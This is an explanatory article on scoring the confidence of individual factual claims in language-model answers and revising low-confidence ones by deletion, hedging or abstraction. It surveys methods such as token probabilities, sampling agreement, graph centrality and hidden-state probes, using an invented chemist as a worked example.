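# Scoring the claims in a generated answer and revising the least certain ones

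## Claims, confidence scores and revision: the basic terms

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one word fragment at a time. When someone asks it for a biography or an explanation, it writes fluent paragraphs that contain some false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Some remedies use software to split the finished answer into single factual statements, give each a number for how likely it is to be correct, and then delete, qualify or blur the statements with the lowest numbers. An alternative is to train the model to leave out or flag doubtful statements as it writes.

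Scoring and revision both start from the fact that long answers are rarely all true or all false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every fact against Wikipedia. An average ChatGPT biography held about 35 facts, and Wikipedia supported 58% of the relevant ones. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The share of its facts that were supported fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and facts late in a biography were supported less often than those near the start. Newer models make fewer mistakes but still mix true and false claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies by Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 73% of the individual claims were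 correct but only 46% of the sentences were, since one wrong date makes a whole sentence incorrect.

A single score for the whole text is of little use here because it doesn't show which claims are uncertain. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist and dates her Nobel Prize to 1901 (the physics prize came in 1903). The whole sentence gets an uncertainty score of 0.52, but "Polish physicist" gets 0.08 and "1901" gets 0.81 when they are scored separately. Readers can't rely on tone to spot errors either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models answer questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedging.

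### One biography, step by step

The revision pipeline has six steps: write, decompose, score, select, rewrite, reassemble. Suppose a model writes this about Edith Roke, an invented chemist:

> Edith Roke was a British chemist. Born in Leeds in 1887, she studied in Manchester and worked on synthetic dyes. She taught in Bradford, wrote a textbook and received the Davy Medal. She died in 1951.

Decomposition splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A language model usually does the splitting, guided by instructions and a few examples. Roke's biography yields ten claims, three of which are wrong. She was in fact born in 1884, died in 1953 and never received the medal. The confidence scores below are invented too, as are the round numbers in the last column, which matter only for measuring lost detail.

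| Claim | Correct? | Confidence | People it fits, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roke was a chemist | yes | 0.95 | 10,000 |
| Roke was British | yes | 0.90 | 100,000 |
| Roke worked on synthetic dyes | yes | 0.90 | 100 |
| Roke studied in Manchester | yes | 0.85 | 1,000 |
| Roke received the Davy Medal | **no** | 0.80 | 100 |
| Roke wrote a textbook | yes | 0.75 | 10,000 |
| Roke taught in Bradford | yes | 0.70 | 1,000 |
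| Roke was born in Leeds | yes | 0.45 | 1,000 |
| Roke was born in 1887 | **no** | 0.40 | 10,000 |
| Roke died in 1951 | **no** | 0.30 | 10,000 |

A system can get such scores by asking the model for them, by reading the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or by comparing several answers to the same question. The system then revises each claim whose score falls below a set confidence level, called the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it revises the birthplace and the two dates but leaves the medal, which scored 0.80, unchanged.

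There are three ways to revise the claim about Roke's birth year. Redaction deletes it. Hedging expresses doubt instead, as in "I am not sure when Roke was born". Abstraction replaces it with something vaguer and more likely to be true, such as "Roke was born in the 1880s". *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes a form of abstraction in which the model writes increasingly vague versions of a claim, scores each one, and keeps the most specific version that clears the threshold. For Roke, the versions and their scores might be "1887" (0.40), "the late 1880s" (0.45), "the 1880s" (0.70) and "the nineteenth century" (0.95). The model would then keep "the 1880s" with a threshold of 0.5, or "the nineteenth century" with a threshold of 0.9. If no version clears the threshold, the claim is deleted. Finally, a language model joins the remaining claims into readable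 prose.

Decomposition can damage claims before any scoring starts, for example by removing their context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Without the date and the exclusion, the figure is hard to check and may be false. To avoid this problem, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) requires that a claim be understandable by itself and mean the same alone as it did in the text. However, restoring the context may make the claims nearly identical to one another, as *DnDScore* (2024) points out.

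Overlapping claims distort the counts. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins that breaks into four nested claims, from "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" down to "was a pilot". If a decomposer added "Roke was a British chemist" to the table above, the share of correct claims would rise from 7 in 10 to 8 in 11, although the reader would learn nothing new. The paper reports that models can score above 80% on such measures just by repeating obvious truths.

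### Uncertainty is not error

The claim about Roke's medal has a high score even though it is false, while the true claim about her birthplace has a low one. Both mismatches occur with real models, because a confidence score describes the model's behaviour and a claim's correctness depends on the world.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate two kinds of mistake that look alike in the text. A model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one run and a wrong variant on the next. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and repeated sampling exposes them because the answers disagree. A misconception that the model picked up from its training data comes out the same every time, so comparing samples doesn't reveal it. Models can also hallucinate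 on questions they have the knowledge to answer correctly, sometimes with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of these hallucinations, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty, and low certainty in many correct answers.

Goren and colleagues concede that their method may leave a false claim unchanged if it gets a high confidence score, which limits what revision can correct.

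### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two senses. The first is that it ranks claims well, so that correct claims tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Roke's seven correct and three wrong claims form 21 pairs. All seven correct claims outscore both false dates, but only four outscore the false medal claim, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. For comparison, the hedges that models produced unprompted in *Wrong with Confidence* separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56.

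The score may also be calibrated, meaning it can be read as a probability. Of all claims scored 0.8, for example, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from being calibrated. To compute it, one sorts claims into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in the bin. With two bins split at 0.5, Roke's lower bin has an average score of 0.38 and one correct claim out of three; the upper bin has an average of 0.84 and six correct out of seven. The ECE is 0.03, which is excellent, but ten claims are far too few to show that the scores are calibrated.

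Halving every score in the table leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.86, but the ECE rises to 0.35. If every claim were scored 0.70 instead, calibration would be perfect, since 70% of the claims are correct, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5 because the score would no longer distinguish between them. Real scores can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. One score that Bouchard and colleagues tested, built on the PageRank algorithm, ranked the claims in Gemini 2.5 Pro's science and geography answers better than any other score they tested (AUROC 0.67), but its ECE was consistently above 0.6.

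*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one right output, such as multiplying matrices. Having a model reason before it answered improved its calibration error by 61% but worsened its AUROC by 23%. Calibration improved because the models were right more often, not because they had become better at judging their own errors.

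Their study also shows why the choice of claims to compare matters. A score that is high for every claim about Marie Curie and low for every claim about Edith Roke can get a high AUROC when claims from many answers are pooled, but it doesn't help decide which line of Roke's biography to cut. Revision depends on comparing claims within the same answer. When Amit and colleagues compared items this way, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, though these figures may not apply to biographies because the items were things like matrix entries.

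### Measuring the answer before and after

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train models to hedge and define two measures. Factual accuracy (FA) is the number of correct claims divided by all claims stated without a hedge. Uncertain accuracy (UA) is the share of hedged claims about which the model lacked knowledge. They estimate UA by turning each hedged claim back into a short question, such as "When was Roke born?", and counting the hedge as justified if the model answers wrongly. They leave out sweeping hedges such as "I am not sure about her early life".

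FA's denominator excludes hedged claims, so a model can raise its FA without stating any more correct facts. An answer that states one true claim and hedges thirty others scores 100%. FA therefore needs a second metric alongside it to measure how much information the reader loses to hedging.

Risk and coverage, the pair that Goren and colleagues use, supply one. Risk is the share of retained claims that are wrong. Coverage is the share of the original content that survives. The simplest way to measure coverage is to count claims, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists the fraction of claims retained among the standard metrics. But a count would give abstraction full marks for swapping "1887" for "the 1880s". Goren and colleagues instead weight each claim by how far it narrows down the possible subjects:

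information = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of all people)

In the database Wikidata, about 20,000 of 12.4 million people were born in London, so the claim "born in London" has a weight of 0.39, while "born in England" has a weight of 0.28. A claim that fits everybody has a weight of zero. In the table's made-up world, "born in 1887" fits 10,000 people in a million and has a weight of 0.33, while "born in the 1880s" fits 100,000 and has a weight of 0.17.

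We apply each kind of revision to the three claims that scored below 0.5. Abstraction changes the dates to "the 1880s" and "the 1950s" and Leeds to "Yorkshire". The resulting description fits 10,000 people. For the hedged version, we assume the model gets both dates wrong when asked directly but correctly names Leeds.

| Version | Claims stated outright | Correct | FA | Risk | Coverage | UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
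| Original | 10 | 7 | 70% | 30% | 100% | none hedged |
| Redacted | 7 | 6 | 86% | 14% | 73% | none hedged |
| Hedged | 7 | 6 | 86% | 14% | 73% | 67% |
| Abstracted | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 88% | none hedged |

Hedging and redaction have the same risk and coverage, because "I am not sure when Roke was born" rules nobody out, though the hedge at least tells the reader that something is missing. Abstraction does better on both measures, but the example favors it. If Roke had died in 1949, "the 1950s" would be false as well. The false claim about the medal remains in all three revised versions. Catching it would require a threshold above 0.80, and redaction would then also remove the claims about the textbook and the Bradford post. Risk would fall to zero and coverage to 38%.

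### Revise, train or combine

Training the model to deal with its own doubtful claims means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Three methods recur. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers until it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shifts probability towards the better answer without training a separate model to assign rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

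Goren and colleagues favor revising an answer after the model generates it. Their method does not change the model's weights, works with any confidence score, and lets whoever deploys it set the confidence threshold.

Yang and colleagues would rather train the model to express doubt in the running text. They argue that this is closer to how people communicate, and that scoring every answer after the fact takes much more computation when the model is used. Some of the background to this view comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Their main remedy, however, is to change how existing benchmarks score answers.

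The third position is to combine the two, either by revising a trained model's output or by training on revised answers. Goren and colleagues call their method complementary to training for factuality. Yang and colleagues already build training examples by decomposing answers, hedging selected claims and reassembling the text, but they select the claims by checking them against outside sources instead of by confidence score.

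## How confidence in each claim is estimated

The methods below score a claim without looking it up. They use the model that wrote the claim, sometimes with a second model to compare texts, and they differ in how much access to the first model they need. Companies that sell a model over the internet often return only text. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can also read the probability of each word and the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes before choosing that word. Researchers call a method black-box if it needs only text and white-box if it needs more.

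| Method | Access needed | Extra work for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the words considered | None, or a quick comparison of alternative words |
| P(True) | Probability of the word "True" | One short question per claim |
| Verbalised confidence | Text | One short question per claim, or almost nothing |
| Agreement across samples | Text | Several more answers, and a check of every claim against each |
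| Claim-response graph | Text | The same, plus splitting and merging the claims of several answers |
| Questions about each claim | Text | New questions, several replies to each, and comparisons |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states | Very little, once someone has trained the probe |

### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the tokens. The model has already computed these probabilities by the time the answer is finished, so a score based on them doesn't require it to generate more text.

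Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, start from three simple versions. One multiplies the probabilities of all the words in the claim:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the word probabilities gives longer claims lower scores. Four words with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66, while twelve such words give 0.28. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities before converting back, so both claims get a perplexity of 1.11 (lower is more confident). The remaining version uses entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when a single next word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more words. The claim's uncertainty is the highest entropy at any of its words. In preliminary tests this maximum worked better than the average or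 the minimum, perhaps because one doubtful word, such as a year, is enough to make a claim false.

All three share a weakness: a model can hesitate over a word for reasons that have nothing to do with facts. Suppose the biography of Edith Roke also contains the sentence "Her father was a doctor". After "Her father was a", the model had these options:

| Next word | Probability | Relation to "doctor" |
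|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.30 | the word chosen |
| physician | 0.20 | same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.10 | contradicts it |
| prominent | 0.40 | starts a different claim |

The chosen word has a probability of only 0.30, which looks like serious doubt. But "physician" would have told the reader the same thing, and "prominent" would have led to some other statement about him. Only "lawyer" is a rival account of what he did for a living. Fadeeva and colleagues' claim-conditioned probability (CCP) keeps the hesitation that matters and discards the rest:

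CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)]

For "doctor" this is (0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10), or 0.83. To sort the alternatives, the method substitutes each one for the original word in the sentence and passes both versions to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller network that labels one text as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards another. Function words such as "a" and "in" automatically get a CCP of 1. A claim's confidence score is the product of the CCPs of all its words. In Fadeeva and colleagues' example, a biography of Madonna, CCP flags a wrong number of awards, whereas multiplying the words' raw probabilities flags a correct claim.

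The NLI model makes CCP slower than it looks. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, report that such comparisons can take longer than writing the answer did. Their replacement, KTC, runs on an ordinary processor and decides which tokens contradict each other from word statistics in Wikipedia. For each candidate token it lists the tokens that most often appear directly before or after it, and then compares the lists:

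non-contradiction = 1 − shared neighbours / length of the shorter list

If a model has written "$1," and its candidates for the next token are "699" and "499", the two have similar neighbours because either could fill the same slot, so they get a low non-contradiction score. "An" and "the" have different neighbours and get a high score. If one token is the beginning of the other, the score is set at 1, since the model can still add the missing part. The method would fail if synonyms also had similar neighbours, because they would get low scores too. Dentan and colleagues tested 100 pairs of synonyms, 100 pairs of a general and a more specific term, and 100 pairs of words that were merely related. The first two groups scored substantially higher than the third, as the method requires.

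KTC then combines these scores with the model's probabilities in a single matrix and computes the matrix's von Neumann entropy, which applies the entropy formula to its eigenvalues. For two candidates with a probability of 0.5 each, the result is ln 2 (about 0.69), the same as their ordinary entropy, if they contradict each other completely. If they are fully compatible, it falls towards zero by an amount that depends on a setting. It is also near zero when one candidate has almost all the probability, whatever the alternatives mean. KTC ran more than eight times as fast as the NLI-based methods, even though those used a graphics processor.

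### Asking the model directly

Kadavath and colleagues proposed a different use of token probabilities in 2022, under the name P(True). A new prompt shows the model the claim and asks whether it is true or false. The confidence score is the probability that the reply begins with "True":

confidence = P(first token of the reply = "True")

P(True) is the probability the model gives to the reply "True" when asked about a claim, and it can take any value between 0 and 1. Closed models often don't expose that probability, so *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) asks ten times and uses the share of "True" replies. This takes ten calls per claim and allows only eleven possible scores. In another variant, the prompt also contains several alternative answers, so the model can compare the claim with other things it might have written.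 *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) includes this variant among the 19 methods it tests. P(True) works poorly when a model agrees with nearly everything. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B judged 93.8% of claims true.

With verbalised confidence, the model writes down how confident it is, so the method needs no probabilities. Jiang and colleagues offer the model six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)", and convert the phrase it picks into a number. Zhang and colleagues ask for a number from 0 to 100. With six options and thirty claims, many claims must tie, so moving the threshold adds or removes whole groups at once.

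Requesting the scores in the same prompt that splits the answer into claims takes less compute. Jiang and colleagues took their prompt from earlier work by Mohri and Hashimoto. Under its instructions, obvious facts get a score of 1 and very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people, get 0. This wording may lead a model to rate how obscure a claim is, even when it knows the answer.

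### Agreement across samples

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much, so the same prompt produces a different answer each time. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this variation to detect hallucinations. It samples several more answers and checks whether each sentence of the original is consistent with them. Applied to single claims, the simplest form is a count:

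confidence = number of samples that support the claim / number of samples

An NLI model or a language model decides whether a sample supports the claim. LUQ, a 2024 method by Caiqi Zhang and colleagues, uses graded judgements instead. As Bouchard and colleagues write it, the score is an average over the samples:

confidence = average of P(entails) / [P(entails) + P(contradicts)]

LUQ scores sentences and LUQ-atomic scores claims. NLI models work poorly on long texts, so another version, LUQ-pair, compares each sentence only with the most similar sentence in each sample.

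The formulas differ in how they treat samples that don't mention a claim. Suppose that four of ten new biographies of Roke mention her textbook, six don't, and none denies that she wrote one. Counting support gives the textbook a confidence of 0.4, which treats the six omissions as evidence against it. LUQ leaves out the probability of "neutral", so the contribution of a biography that omits the textbook depends on the ratio between two very small probabilities. For example, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction would give 0.67. Zhang and colleagues exclude such samples when they build their training labels, which would give the textbook full confidence based on four samples. Exclusion seems better for biographies, where an omission usually reflects how prominent a fact is, but it makes some scores depend on very few samples.

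Checking claims against the sampled answers takes more compute than generating those answers. In the experiments in *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), writing five answers on a topic took 1,331 tokens on average. Having a language model check which answers supported which claims took 135,597, about a hundred times as many. These checks covered the claims from all five answers, so scoring just one answer should take roughly a fifth as many tokens, still far more than the sampling. A small NLI model can do these checks with much less compute.

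### Turning the claim into a question

Two biographies can differ in length, order and choice of detail while agreeing on every fact they share. It is easier to compare replies to one narrow question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, whose work on confabulations came up in the first section, use this idea to apply semantic entropy to long answers:

1. A language model writes a question to which the claim is the answer, such as "When was Edith Roke born?"
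2. The original model answers the question several times.
3. Software groups the replies by meaning, putting two replies together if each entails the other. "1884" and "She was born in 1884" go in one group.
4. The entropy of the group sizes is the claim's uncertainty.

Suppose that of ten replies, six give 1884, three give 1887 and one gives 1890. The groups hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the replies, so:

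entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy computed with the natural logarithm. The entropy can range from 0, if all ten replies agree, to ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ. Without the grouping step, differences in wording would count as disagreement.

Entropy computed from the new replies alone does not depend on the date in the biography. Roke's biography gives 1887, which only three of the ten replies support, but the entropy would be the same 0.90 if it gave 1884. If all ten replies gave 1884, the entropy would be 0 even though every one of them contradicted the biography. Adding the biography's own date to the pool would raise the entropy in that case to only 0.30.

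Bakman and colleagues compare three ways to apply uncertainty scores designed for short answers to the claims in a long one. The simplest scores the claim as if it were the whole reply to the original prompt. This fits poorly because "Roke was born in 1887" is an unlikely complete response to a request for a biography, whether or not the date is right. The second method scores the claim as the answer to a question written for it. The third also has the model answer that question anew and checks whether the new answer matches the claim. If it does, the method scores the new answer; if it doesn't, the claim gets infinite uncertainty. The third method generally worked best with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and asking several questions per claim and averaging the scores usually improved it further.

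### The claim-response graph

Counting how many samples support a claim gives every sample equal weight, but a sample that agrees with the others on most points may be more reliable than one that differs from them. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues draw a graph, a network of points and links, with the sampled responses on one side and the claims on the other.

The method samples five or ten responses, splits five of them into claims, and has a language model merge the lists so that each distinct claim appears once. The same model then checks every claim against every response and links the two wherever the response entails the claim. The experiments had more than 20 claims per topic, so each topic required over 100 checks with five responses and over 200 with ten.

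Network researchers have many measures of how central a point is. The simplest, degree centrality, is the number of links a point has. For a claim, this is the number of responses that support it, so counting agreement turns out to be one measure in a larger family. Closeness centrality uses distance instead, meaning the number of links on the shortest path between two points:

closeness = (number of points − 1) / sum of distances to all other points

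(A correction, not shown here, handles graphs that fall into separate pieces.)

In one example, three responses about Roke (A, B and C) largely agree, while a fourth (D) gives a different account that shares only one claim with them.

| Claim | Supported by | Share of responses | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roke was a chemist | A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Roke worked on dyes | A, B, C | 0.75 | 16 | 0.50 |
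| Roke studied in Manchester | A, B, C | 0.75 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Roke wrote a textbook | A | 0.25 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Roke emigrated to Canada | D | 0.25 | 24 | 0.33 |

The claims about the textbook and the move to Canada each have one supporting response, so counting gives them the same score. Closeness ranks the textbook claim higher because it comes from a response that agrees with the others. For the same reason, closeness would give a lower score to a true claim that appeared in an unusual response.

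Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on about 100 people from the FActScore biographies and 100 subjects of other kinds from a dataset called PopQA, using GPT-4-Turbo and Wikipedia to label the claims. With five responses, closeness ranked true claims above false ones more reliably than counting did in every setting:

| Model | Dataset | AUROC, counting | AUROC, closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | FActScore | 0.835 | 0.892 |
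| GPT-4 | FActScore | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3-70B | FActScore | 0.801 | 0.857 |
| GPT-3.5 | PopQA | 0.758 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4 | PopQA | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3-70B | PopQA | 0.735 | 0.772 |

Part of the gain from closeness probably comes from breaking ties, since five responses allow only a few different counts. With ten responses, its advantage shrank in all six settings. But false claims also lay farther from other claims in the graph than true ones did, which fits the idea that false claims tend to come from stories the other samples don't share. Two of the other centrality measures tested, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, did worse than counting throughout.

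Closeness has not outperformed counting everywhere. On a third dataset, Natural Questions, Jiang and colleagues found that the two performed about equally, although its labels were less reliable. Fan and colleagues compared them on six models and got average AUROCs of 0.841 for closeness and 0.833 for counting on FActScore, but 0.714 and 0.723 on LongFact, a set of prompts on broader topics. Bouchard and colleagues found that checking claims directly against sampled responses did as well as or better than more complicated scores, including those based on graphs. Counting is therefore a sensible default, but closeness is worth trying when there are few samples and many ties.

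Jiang and colleagues also use the graph to write a better answer. They pool the distinct claims from all the split responses, drop those whose confidence falls below a threshold, and have a language model combine the rest into a paragraph. Unlike a revision of one draft, the final text can include a reliable claim that the first response left out. They tested this with GPT-3.5 on answers about 180 people. When the new answers contained as many claims as ordinary ones, the share of correct claims was up to 18% higher. At 95% precision, the closeness version kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative. Compared with filtering a single response, pooling gave better results when the answer had to contain many claims, but its accuracy peaked at a lower level.

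### Questioning the model about its own claims

Comparing samples fails when most of them start from the same false premise. A model chooses each word based on the words before it, so once it has given somebody the wrong profession, it tends to add details that fit the mistake. In an example from Fan and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect and added a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 claims in the answer were false, yet three of the five samples supported the claim that he was an Irish architect.

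Their method, IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification), takes each claim out of the story and questions the model about it separately. A prompt turns the claim into up to three questions, and the model answers each one several times in a new session. The model then estimates, as a percentage, how far those answers contradict the claim and everything before it in the original response. The claim's faithfulness is what remains:

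faithfulness = 1 − average contradiction

When asked for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated how strongly each answer contradicted the claim at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, which gave the claim a faithfulness score of 0.17, far below the 0.60 from counting samples. Neither answer was right, but the disagreement showed that the claim was a guess. The 0.5 shows how rough these ratings can be, since "architect" hardly contradicts "Irish architect".

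An invented detail can also pass the questioning. When asked about the claim that Byrne had won an architecture prize, the model named other prizes. A person can win several, so these answers did not contradict the claim, and faithfulness was 0.72. The samples were more useful here because only one of the five supported the claim. IUQ combines the two signals for this reason.

It also passes doubt down the text. Because a false premise can spoil everything that follows, the unfaithfulness of each claim adds to a penalty on later claims, fading with distance:

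penalty on claim i = sum over claims j ≤ i of (1 − faithfulness of j) × e^(−λ(i − j))

The constant λ sets how fast the effect fades. In the paper's final formula, uncertainty is this penalty multiplied by the share of supporting samples. Taken literally, the formula makes a claim more uncertain the more samples support it. In the discussion of Byrne, support instead provides confidence and unfaithfulness lowers it, which is presumably what Fan and colleagues intended.

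IUQ's average AUROC over six models was 0.864 on FActScore and 0.740 on LongFact, about two points above the best alternative on each. To test whether the false premise matters, Fan and colleagues compared the new answers with the claims after the one in question instead of those before it. The AUROC fell for all six models on FActScore and for five of the six on LongFact, as their explanation predicts. Removing the fading penalty had a smaller effect, lowering the average for four of the models on FActScore from 0.856 to 0.849.

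Fan and colleagues put token use at about 47% above that of the graph method. That comparison includes the tokens they used to check claims against Wikipedia, a step needed only to grade the results. Without that step, the difference rises to about 81%.

### Probes on hidden states

This sampling and questioning has to be repeated for every new answer. A probe moves most of the work to training. It is a small network that takes a larger model's hidden states as input and learns to predict something from them, in this case how uncertain the model is. An early example, SAPLMA, trains a classifier on the hidden state at the last token of answers that people have marked right or wrong, and gives one score for the whole answer. SpanUQ, built by Zhang and colleagues, finds the claims in an answer and scores each one without generating more text.

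**Making the labels.** A probe needs examples to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues took theirs from agreement between samples. They collected 20,000 prompts, mostly factual questions along with requests for explanations and biographies. For each prompt, Qwen3-14B wrote one main answer, choosing the most probable token at every step, and 20 more at a higher temperature. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into claims, marked the stretch of text (the span) that expressed each one, and judged whether each of the 20 samples supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is:

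uncertainty = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

If 5 samples supported Roke's birth year, 9 contradicted it and 6 left it out, the label would be 9/14, or 0.64. Claims that no sample mentioned were dropped. About 62% of the labels were below 0.1 and 18% were above 0.9, so the samples usually either agreed with the main answer or consistently contradicted it.

To test whether these labels matched the truth, five people outside the project checked 2,000 spans against outside sources. They judged 5.8% of the spans with labels below 0.2 to be false, 47.0% of those between 0.4 and 0.6, and 87.6% of those at 0.8 or above. Treating any label of 0.5 or more as "false" matched their verdicts 89.4% of the time. Of the spans with labels of 0.5 or more, 22.3% were true. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of these and found that the samples disagreed in 40, so the model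 was unsure of something it had got right. Of the spans with low labels, 8.6% were false, because the model repeated the same mistake across samples.

To find the spans, SpanUQ uses the hidden states that Qwen3-14B produces for every token at each of its 40 layers. In tests of single layers, layers 20 to 26 predicted the labels best. SpanUQ averages the hidden states from layers 22, 24 and 26, reduces the result from 5,120 numbers per token to 512, and runs it through a small network that adds information from the other tokens to each token's representation.

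The next part comes from DETR, a system for finding objects in photographs. SpanUQ has 32 slots, and each can locate one span by predicting its start and end, along with a score for whether it has found a real span. An answer contains about 15 spans on average, so many slots stay empty and the software discards them. During training, a matching algorithm pairs each labelled span with the slot that fits it best. Two slots can cover some of the same words, which matters because claims often overlap. In "the British chemist Edith Roke", the name belongs to both the claim about her nationality and the one about her profession. A standard tagger that gives each token a single label can't represent this overlap.

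SpanUQ scores each span using the tokens between its predicted start and end, giving more weight to the informative ones. In "won the prize in 1903", the year should count for more than "the". It then predicts a probability distribution over possible uncertainty values. This distribution is a mixture of three beta distributions, which are flexible curves on the range from 0 to 1. The mixture can put one curve near 0, another near 1 and a third in between, so it can represent labels that cluster at both ends better than a single curve can. The distribution's average is the span's first score. SpanUQ feeds the first set of scores back through the same network to get a second estimate, and the final score is 70% the second estimate and 30% the first.

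Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, of which there are about 25 million, and not the language model's. The probe learns only to find spans for the first 15 passes through the data, then learns to score them as well for up to 25 more. One part of the training objective compares pairs of spans from the same answer, as revision must also do, and penalises the probe if it doesn't score the more uncertain span clearly higher.

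For each language model, preparing the data took about 40 hours of GPU time and $1,000 in fees for Claude, and training the probe took 3 to 9 hours. Scoring an answer then takes less than 50 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 5 seconds to write it. That is fast enough to score answers as users receive them, or to supply rewards while training a model. A probe works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on, so Zhang and colleagues trained a separate one for each of the five models they tested. Anyone who replaces or retrains the underlying model would probably have to train a new probe.

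SpanUQ can also miss mistakes that recur in every sample, because its labels miss them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text, which could sometimes let the probe do better than its labels, but they haven't tested this separately. They advise against presenting unflagged text as verified.

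## The case for revising the answer after it is written

A company that builds a product on another firm's language model usually can't retrain it and can only send prompts and edit the replies. The most practical argument for revision is that it works with closed models, because with a black-box confidence score it needs only text. Revision also leaves the model unchanged, so it can't harm the model's other abilities. When a better model comes out, the company can put it into the same pipeline and set the threshold again.

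Revision is also more selective than fine-tuning, which can change how a model responds to any prompt, including those it already answered well. A reviser targets the claims that score below a threshold, and it can log each change next to the score that triggered it. The operator can change the threshold at any time, so a medical publisher could set it to 0.95 and a quiz app could use the same model with a threshold of 0.5.

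The weak points are the scores, which may miss wrong claims, and the draft, which may contain little worth saving.

### Earlier ways to repair a draft

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write articles one sentence at a time, checking each sentence and repairing any errors it found before writing the next. The model listed the key details in each sentence, such as a date or a birthplace, and software scored each detail by the lowest probability among its tokens. The model then wrote a yes-or-no question about each low-scoring detail, answered it using web search results, and repaired the sentence if the check failed. The researchers checked the first five sentences on each of 150 topics by hand and found that the procedure cut the hallucination rate from 47.5% to 14.5%.

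Much of that gain probably came from searching the web. The model caught 46% of the false details when it had to answer such questions from memory, compared with 88% when it could search. Some repairs also made a sentence true but no longer about its original subject. For example, the model had described one Harry S. Kennedy as the 35th US president, and it changed the name to John F. Kennedy.

Varshney and colleagues argue against waiting until the answer is complete to revise it. In their data, a sentence was more likely to be wrong if an earlier one was wrong, so fixing an error early might prevent later ones. The pattern could also arise because a model that lacks information about a subject tends to get both early and late sentences wrong. But one error can certainly lead to others. The model in the previous section described Rory Byrne as an architect, then invented buildings and awards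 to match. Revising the finished answer can remove those inventions, but it can't recover the biography the model might have written from a correct start.

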